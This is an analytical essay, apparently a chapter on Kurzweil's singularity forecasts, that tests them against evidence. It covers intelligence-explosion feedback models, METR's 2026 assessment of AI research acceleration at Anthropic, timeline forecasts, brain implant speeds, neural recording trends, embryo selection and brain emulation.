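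- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers allowed for disasters and for people deciding not to go ahead. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept his whole argument and still reject every date Kurzweil gives.

Chalmers argued that people could get from AI to AI+ because they will probably build AI by a method they can extend. For example, engineers can extend the method of training a network by training a larger one. Having children reliably produces human intelligence, but people can't extend that method to produce greater intelligence.

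The step from AI+ to AI++ is more open to doubt. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a system 10 per cent better than its designer can design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and intelligence doubles about every seven generations. But if each gain is half as large as the previous one, so that 10 per cent is followed by 5 and then 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

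### When feedback accelerates progress

The research equation turns this doubt into a condition. It gives the growth rate of technology as k × R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort and A is the level of technology. Suppose that AI does all the research, that A is the efficiency of AI software, and that the number of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

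growth rate of software = k × A^(λ − β).

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing. In every case, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

With β at 1 and λ at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so all the doublings together take about 7.7 times as long as the first. With λ at 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table shows the total time if the first doubling takes one year.

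| Improvement in software | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| About 1,000-fold (10) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| About 1,000,000-fold (20) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Without limit | 7.7 years | never | never |

The accelerating path is less than three years ahead of the fading one after five doublings, but almost a century ahead after twenty. A forecaster watching the first year or two of automated research could therefore find it very hard to tell which path AI was on.

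Acceleration can also be gradual. With λ at 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes nearly six years if the first doubling takes a year, but less than a year if the first doubling takes two months. The rate of software progress when AI takes over the research therefore matters as much as whether λ exceeds β.

Even feedback too weak to cause runaway growth could speed up software progress a lot while companies keep adding chips. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, research effort that grows by 10 per cent a year leads to software growth of 8 per cent a year when people do the research. If AI does the research, 10 per cent annual growth in chips eventually leads to 40 per cent annual growth in software, because better software also adds to the research effort.

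### Estimates of the ratio

The condition depends on the ratio of λ to β, which varies widely between fields. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, the ratio is about 5 for computer chips and below a third for the American economy as a whole. Progress would accelerate dramatically if AI software resembled chips, but feedback would fade quickly if it resembled the wider economy.

In their 2025 paper "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?", Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated the ratio for AI software. They used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2, the same as in the accelerating example. They thought an explosion would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but put the chance of more than ten years' progress at only about 20 per cent.

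Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical. He calculated in September that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he may be doing the same.

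The estimates differ partly because staff, computing and software have all grown together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, points out that AI companies hold the data that would settle the matter, and discusses the case for publishing them.

### Experiments and computing power

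The equation so far assumes that research consists only of thinking. AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training networks, which takes chips. If AI did all the thinking instantly but experiments still took 40 per cent of a project's original time, the project would go only two and a half times as fast.

Economists often use a gentler version, in which research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing. With a fixed number of chips, four times as much labour yields only twice as much research effort. This halves the effect of feedback, so λ has to be more than twice β for progress to accelerate. In the example with λ at 1.2 and β at 1, progress now slows, with each doubling taking about 1.3 times as long as the last.

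But better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If researchers can run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips whenever software becomes twice as efficient, computing for experiments effectively grows along with labour and the original condition applies again. The objection therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. The podcast from Forethought discusses two major advances that help only at large scale: the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, in which a network uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. An AI researcher who could run only small experiments might have tried either one and discarded it.

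Data could also run short. Davidson thinks this wouldn't stop an explosion, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has some evidence for that. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in the subjects the text covers.

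### Whether AI can do the research

In November, Patel (2026) changed his forecast, largely because of what had happened in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

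Patel describes how AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas would add little to mathematicians' understanding, but it could produce a better model.

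A company can also check many of the results by computer. It can measure how well a new model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, replied that finding a measure AI can't game is most of the work. METR's time horizons support her point, since AI has done best on tasks that a computer can mark. Patel's best reply is that general improvements show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at writing text and generating pictures.

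Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts part of this. He expects that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train networks on many chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier to run, but will not make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, AI could automate most of the hours researchers now work and still leave them short of good ideas.

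### What METR found at Anthropic

Some executives said the intelligence explosion had begun, although nobody outside their companies had measured it. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", but neither offered a measurement.

METR published one on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with a team equivalent to two or three full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

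METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

The published estimate relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. All these comparisons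 depend on the assumption, which Lewis questioned, that points on the index are equal steps in ability.

The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The unreleased models fit a faster pace of progress better. A single jump brings all later dates forward by the same amount, whereas a faster pace brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

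Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of ability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, caused by models that reason before answering. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

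Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on missing evidence, and listed what it could and couldn't discuss. It also said much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

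According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis most to judge whether λ exceeds β. The public evidence that progress has sped up is reasonably good. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, and the evidence on whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups is weakest.

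### How much faster the researchers are working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. AI ability depends on both methods and the computing power used in training, and AI researchers mainly improve the methods. If better methods accounted for half to two-thirds of past growth in ability, methods must improve two and a half to three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

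She then assumes that labour and computing for experiments are equally important, so labour has to rise by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so researchers need more and more help from AI to keep the new pace. She therefore puts the present figure at perhaps 10 times, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company, but describes this as very uncertain.

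Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is only weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

METR's estimate counts against the strictest form of the experiments objection. If methods now improve two to three times as fast because of AI, the work that AI can't speed up used to take at most a third to a half of researchers' time. But that work could still become a firm limit soon.

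Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

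### Turning a doubled pace into dates

A faster pace brings dates considerably closer, even without further acceleration. A threshold three years away at the old pace is 28 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months at twice, and a year at three times.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's findings to forecast the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They calculated that AI by itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast (80 per cent of a 90 per cent increase is about 70 per cent). They then made several forecasts, most of them simple extrapolations.

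| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | How many times faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
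| Davidson's toy model | Feedback from software alone, assuming it is strong enough to run away | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Full simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The date for research taste depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The date for uplift per index point is December if the staff's reports are accurate, or July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since. The first three methods leave out further feedback, so most of the case for 2027 assumes that progress will continue at its recent rate.

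The choice of curve still matters over such a short period. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. A straight line through 1 and 26 per cent reaches 100 per cent in February 2028. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 90 per cent around February 2027 and 99 per cent around June. Either forecast could be too early if the remaining tasks are the hardest for AI.

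Lifland and colleagues ran their main model many times with different settings and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. AI was typically already as good as a median human researcher at choosing experiments by September, and feedback produced the remaining progress. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later because progress was accelerating less quickly in the runs that remained.

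The team admitted that the speed-up had been unlikely under its model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. The team looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

The February date is therefore poorly supported. METR's estimate is uncertain, and anyone who trusted the old model should have needed strong evidence to accept a result that was so unlikely under it. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. METR's report would then raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4 per cent to only 20 per cent. Anyone who thinks the old model was wrong can accept METR's figure more readily, but has little reason to trust the model's account of what happens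 next.

The team gave the simple methods a lot of weight. They expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there was no deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of AI beating top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

Others make similar but less extreme forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the date a lot. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year without any slowdown. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation also gives superintelligence within a year.

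### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. He debated the question with Kokotajlo on 27 November in the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

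Erdil's main reason is that he doubts software progress alone can produce an intelligence explosion. AI would have to keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, through many tenfold improvements, before the gains faded. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to consider this likely. In terms of the research equation, he doubts that λ exceeds β once experiments and data are taken into account, and the published part of METR's assessment doesn't settle whether it does.

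In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, or roughly 2045. He saw no existing trend that required AI to automate everything within two or three years. He also expected AI agents to be held back by Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle most with things people find easy, such as seeing and moving around.

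Moravec's paradox is a good reason to expect full automation to take longer than the automation of AI research, since software research requires no physical work. It is a weaker argument against Kokotajlo's view that AI will automate its own research first and then quickly overcome its other weaknesses. One of these weaknesses is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. Kokotajlo expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" as progress accelerates, but they won't if learning a job still takes months of real experience.

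Erdil's two numbers also show how much his forecast depends on feedback. He gives a 20 per cent chance of an explosion before 2029, and his median is 2040. If we treat his two targets as roughly the same, these numbers imply that he gives AI less than a 40 per cent chance of reaching the target by 2040 if there is no explosion before 2029. His median therefore falls between an explosion in the next few years and a much slower path that probably lasts beyond 2040.

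Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game sold on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

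## Project the augmentation of human brains

Kurzweil expects the superintelligence of 2045 to be partly human, so his forecast requires engineers to build fast computers and capable AI and to connect them to living brains. The curves for the connection measure the size of tiny machines, the speed of brain implants and the number of neurons an instrument can record at once. Most of them show much slower progress than the curves for AI.

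### Nanobots in the capillaries

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that by about 2030 engineers would be able to build nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, exchange signals with nearby neurons and communicate with one another by radio. They would scan the brain from inside, and later add new connections between neurons and expand a person's memory a trillionfold. People would inject or swallow them, and could order them to leave. In 2024 he still expected a link between remote computers and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, in the 2030s. He also expected that within about ten years simple brain–computer interfaces would affect daily life as much as smartphones already did.

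The date for nanobots came from a trend in miniaturisation. Kurzweil estimated that technology was shrinking 5.6-fold per decade in each dimension. At that rate, a machine one millimetre long would shrink about 150-fold in 29 years, to seven micrometres, roughly the width of a red blood cell.

Even computer chips, the best case for this trend, didn't keep up with it. The spacing between neighbouring transistors on leading chips fell less than sevenfold, from about 320 nanometres in 2001 to about 48 in 2023. Kurzweil's rate implies a 44-fold fall over that period.

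Robots are further behind. In 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described one measuring about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, with its own computer, sensors and means of swimming. Its longest side is some 40 times the width of a red blood cell. Shrinking it 40-fold would take until about 2047 at Kurzweil's rate, or until the late 2060s at the rate at which transistor spacing has shrunk.

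Engineers can already make simpler devices small enough. Also in 2025, a group at MIT led by Deblina Sarkar attached electronic devices about as wide as a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The immune cells carried the devices through the blood to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated neurons when the researchers shone infrared light on them. This is close to the delivery method Kurzweil imagined. But his nanobots also need sensors, a computer, a radio and a power supply in the same space, and nobody has come close to fitting all of those in. Four years would be a very short time to do that and then show that billions of nanobots are safe in a human brain.

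### From 2 bits a minute to speech

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked a forecast about brain–computer interfaces as an example of mindless extrapolation. In 2002 people could send 2 bits per minute from their brains to a computer. By 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters at 8 bits each. By his account, enthusiasts concluded that brain communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

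The rate grew 20-fold in four years, to 40 bits per minute, so it doubled every 11 months. On the same scale, speech runs at about 7,200 bits per minute (150 words of six characters, counting the space), which is another 7.5 doublings away. An exponential through the two points reaches the speed of speech around 2013, even earlier than the date Nordmann mocked. A straight line through the same points rises by 9.5 bits per minute each year and takes about 750 years to get there.

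For a decade, the straight line was more accurate than the exponential. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* describes a 2017 Stanford study in which the fastest of three volunteers reached 3.7 bits per second, or 222 bits per minute. For that year, the straight line gives 145 bits per minute and the exponential gives 151,000. The comparison is rough because the Stanford researchers counted bits more strictly than Nordmann did, but the exponential was too high by a factor of several hundred.

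Earlier users moved a cursor to one letter after another. Newer implants record from brain areas that control speech while a person tries to talk, and software works out the intended words. The table compares four of these newer implants, using Nordmann's 8 bits per character.

| Speech implant | Words per minute | Bits per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 3,000 | 24% |
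| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 3,700 | 25% |
| University of California, Davis, 2026 | 56 | 2,700 | about 1% in controlled tests |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 3,600 | 6% |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 7,200 | |

By 2023 the best rate was 18 times the straight-line projection for that year, but still thousands of times below the exponential one. A curve from 40 bits in 2006 to 3,700 in 2023 doubles every 2.6 years and reaches the speed of speech in early 2026, which hasn't happened either. The speed record has stood since 2023, though accuracy has improved a great deal.

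江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that the Neuralink figures come mainly from one person's first week with the implant, and that the company hasn't published a full paper. Outsiders don't know whether 75 words per minute is a peak or an average, or whether the company chose the sentences in advance.

The evidence from Davis is stronger because it covers everyday life. The user, Casey Harrell, has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, or between six and seven hours a day on average. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he produced two million words without researchers present and works full time.

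Nordmann objected that sending each bit took far more concentration than speaking does. That described the implants of 2006 well, but Harrell's long days of use suggest that it no longer holds. Nordmann also argued that a true link between mind and machine would require knowing how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. The speech implants avoid that problem by reading the brain's commands to the muscles of speech.

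Typing implants are slower but also accurate. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that one user typed 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, by trying to move their fingers over an ordinary keyboard layout. That is nearly as fast as people text. An earlier implant that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters per minute.

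### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

In all these results, the user regained an ability they had lost. A system that decodes attempted speech can't run much faster than a person can attempt to speak, so its speed should follow an S-curve with a ceiling at normal speech, about 150 words per minute. The best implants already reach half that speed, the point at which a logistic curve's percentage growth rate has fallen to half its initial value. Extending the trend past the ceiling would be a mistake even if every data point were correct.

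Implants most clearly surpass normal ability in moving a cursor. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which describes 21 people using Neuralink implants, cites the company's figure of 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people with a mouse. Several participants have exceeded that range, and one passed 10 bits per second within a week. Compared with 3.7 bits per second in 2017, this is 1.4 doublings in nine years, or about one every six years. Elon Musk said in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. At the pace since 2017, implants would reach 100 bits per second in the late 2040s.

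They may never reach it, because hands and voices might not be what limits people's speed. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on only about 10 bits per second whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game. Nordmann's figure for speech is higher, at 120 bits per second, only because he counted 8 bits per letter, as computers do when they store text. English is so predictable that a letter carries about one bit of information, which puts speech at around 15 bits per second. If the brain itself sets this limit, a better connection to the areas that control muscles won't raise it.

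A healthy person would also have to gain enough to justify brain surgery. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, expects users to query and control AI models more effectively through implants. But people who can talk or type already send questions to AI at the speed of speech and read the answers faster than that, so an implant would have to work much better than a phone.

Imagined speech is one possible way to do so, since people might think words faster than they can say them. Paradromics implanted its first device in a patient in June 2026. By September it had found distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech, but it has not announced a speed for either.

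Kurzweil's link also has to put information into the brain, and the evidence for that is weaker. Cochlear implants restore hearing to deaf people. In 2018 Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in a small group of people with epilepsy. They used patterns recorded when each person remembered something correctly, and scores on a short-term memory test rose by about 35 per cent. This is the nearest thing to augmentation so far, but epilepsy often damages memory, so the patients may have been regaining lost ability. The gain is also far smaller than the trillionfold expansion of memory that Kurzweil forecast.

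### How many neurons an instrument can record

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording published the best-known curve in this field in 2011. As *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) explains, they collected 56 studies from about five decades and plotted the largest number of neurons researchers had recorded at once. The number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They forecast recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and researchers now routinely record that many.

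The extrapolation has held up well and, if anything, was too cautious. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives a doubling time of about seven years, but xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) notes that Stevenson had since shortened his estimate to six. The post fitted newer data with a method that gives more weight to large recordings, and got 4.5 years. Allowing the growth rate to rise gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years. The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give the recent data.

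The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. The next table shows when each trend would reach that number. The electrode rows start from 4,000 neurons in 2025, which is consistent with the "several thousand" that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives for the best probes. The last row starts from the million neurons that researchers have recorded with microscopes in mice.

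| Trend | Doubling time | Whole human cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, original estimate | 7.4 years | 2187 |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's later estimate | 6 years | 2157 |
| Electrodes, recent data weighted more | 4.5 years | 2124 |
| Electrodes, current pace if growth is accelerating | 3.6 years | 2104 |
| Microscopes | about 2 years | 2053 |

None of the electrode trends reaches that point this century. The microscope row is closer to Kurzweil's date, but it depends on a technique that is hard to use in people, in which researchers make an animal's neurons glow when active and film them through a window in the skull. Light scatters in brain tissue, so the method works best near the surface, and it is usually too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future because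 of physical constraints.

A useful link might need far fewer neurons. The San Francisco team reached 78 words per minute with 253 electrodes on the brain's surface, while Neuralink's standard implant has 1,024 electrodes inside the brain. If a million neurons were enough, the accelerating curve in xcorr would reach that number by 2045. But the threshold is a guess, and according to the post, ceilings or new methods could move the projection far in either direction.

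Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. Stevenson and Kording tested how well the activity of some neurons predicts that of others, and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded, so each doubling added about the same amount. If the number of recorded neurons grows exponentially, what researchers can read from them improves only linearly, and even that improvement should level off once the recordings include most of the relevant cells.

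Recording capacity inside people grows even more slowly, because electrodes stop working. According to Popular Science, only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's second patient worked, or 39 per cent. In the first patient, 10 to 15 per cent did. The devices remained useful thanks to their software, but a curve of the number of electrodes manufactured would have overstated what the implants could record.

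### Choosing and editing genes

Genetic enhancement needs no implant. Its simplest form is embryo selection. Parents using IVF create several embryos, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and the parents choose one partly for its predicted intelligence.

The expected gain in IQ depends on how much the embryos differ genetically and how accurately the laboratory can predict IQ from their genes. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed in 2014 that genetic differences among one couple's embryos produce a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it with perfect prediction would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of 100 would gain 18.8 points, and the best of 1,000 would gain 24.3.

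If a test captures only a tenth of the genetic variation, choosing among ten embryos adds about 3.6 IQ points, which is the gain from a perfect test divided by the square root of ten. The geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selection with the tests then available would add about 2.5 points. Better tests could raise the gain, but researchers can't yet check the predictions against adult ability because no selected child is old enough.

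Gene editing could in principle do more, because it isn't limited to the variants that two parents have. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers have linked nearly 4,000 to years of schooling, and a typical one is associated with an extra week or two. Many are only markers near the variant that matters, so editing them would do nothing. He Jiankui announced the first children from edited embryos in 2018, after attempting to change one gene, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. A large gain in intelligence would require hundreds of accurate changes in one embryo. Editing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but many of these genes probably have their effect while the brain is developing.

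Because of that wait, the genetic route can't affect any forecast of the next two decades. A child from an embryo selected today will turn 18 in 2045 and might begin a career in research around 2050. Shulman and Bostrom discussed shortening the cycle by turning stem cells from selected embryos into eggs and sperm and repeating the selection in a laboratory. Ten rounds might add as much as 130 IQ points. Biologists can make working eggs and sperm this way in mice but not yet in people. The resulting child would still take twenty years to grow up, so the method could greatly change a forecast for 2080 but not one for 2045.

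### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would copy a mind onto a computer instead of improving the original. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which only reproduces a brain's outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or not. An emulation running on fast enough hardware could think faster than any living person.

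In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that by the third decade of this century people would be able to map every neuron, connection and synapse in a human brain. He pointed out that scanners were getting sharper with each generation, and that the human genome project had finished on time even though critics said it would take thousands of years. Brain mapping has not progressed the way genome sequencing did.

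| Animal | Largest map of individual connections | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | 100% |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain, about 140,000 neurons | 100% |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | 0.2% |
| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre, about 16,000 neurons | 0.00007% |

People have completely checked only 104 of the 16,000 neurons in the human sample. To map a whole human brain by the end of 2030, researchers would need to map a volume about 1.4 million times as large. That is 20 doublings in four years, or one every ten weeks.

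The historical pace is much slower. The first complete worm map, in 1986, had about 300 neurons, and the adult fly brain followed in 2024. The number of mapped neurons doubled every 4.3 years. At that rate, a mouse brain would follow in the early 2060s and a human brain just after 2100. Like the extrapolation Nordmann criticized, this one is weak because it rests on two points. Recent progress has been faster because AI now does most of the tracing people used to do by hand.

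Cost gives another estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the worm map at $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that of recent work on young zebrafish at about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The true costs with current methods would be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would take up about an exabyte for a mouse and at least 2,000 exabytes for a human, though compression could reduce this by a factor of up to 128. A well-funded programme could afford to map a mouse brain once costs fell somewhat further, but costs would have to fall by a factor of thousands before it could afford to map a human one.

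A wiring map also leaves out much of what makes a brain work. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but very little about the chemicals they use, the receptors on each synapse or the channels that make a neuron easy or hard to excite. A map of dead tissue also can't show how connections change as an animal learns. The worm is the best evidence of how much these gaps matter. Scientists have had its wiring for forty years, yet the best models reproduce only some of its behaviour. Models based on the fly's map have done better than sceptics might have expected, and correctly predicted how certain circuits control feeding and grooming.

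Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations per second, which a single AI chip can do, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. Researchers have also run simulations roughly the size of a human brain on large clusters. But those models used simplified neurons, and nobody had the data to wire them like a real human brain, which faster computers won't provide.

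*Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (Kording, 2011) suggested that molecular methods of recording neurons could improve even faster than computers. Instead of placing an electrode beside each neuron, researchers would have cells record their own activity in molecules, then read those molecules later. Such a record couldn't support a live link to a computer, but it could add the missing information about activity to a map of the brain. Kording expected the difficulty to shift from collecting data to interpreting them.

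### Why living brains take longer

A software company can test a new idea in days and release a new model within months, but an implant company has to design the device, test it in animals, get permission, find volunteers, operate on them, and follow them for years. In November 2025, Paradromics received American approval for its first long-term trial, and it implanted the first participant seven months later. BrainGate, a research consortium, published results from its first paralysed users in 2006. When Scientific American reported on BrainGate's typing implant, American regulators had still not approved any such device for general use in people with paralysis, though China had recently approved one for partial paralysis.

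These delays matter because each new generation of hardware has to go through them again. If a generation of implants takes five years, a generation of AI takes six months, and each one doubles performance, then by 2045 implants would improve about 14-fold and AI about 300-billion-fold. Implant software can improve between operations, which helps explain why accuracy has risen so quickly, but it can't recover signals from neurons the electrodes don't reach.

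Regulators weigh the risks of surgery against its benefits, which further delays enhancement. A person who can't speak may accept a risk of infection or bleeding that would make no sense for someone who wants to search the internet slightly faster. DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, said in 2025 that he expected an otherwise healthy person to receive an implant within three or four years. One such operation would show that a surgeon was willing to perform it, but a forecast of widespread augmentation would need evidence that the implant benefited the user.

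The economist Robin Hanson gave a more general reason for doubt in a 1990s reply to Vinge. He argued that people find the easy ways of increasing intelligence first, so each further improvement takes more work. The embryo figures show this pattern. Going from one embryo to ten gains 11.5 points, going from ten to 100 adds 7.3, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 5.5. Evolution may also have used up some easy improvements.

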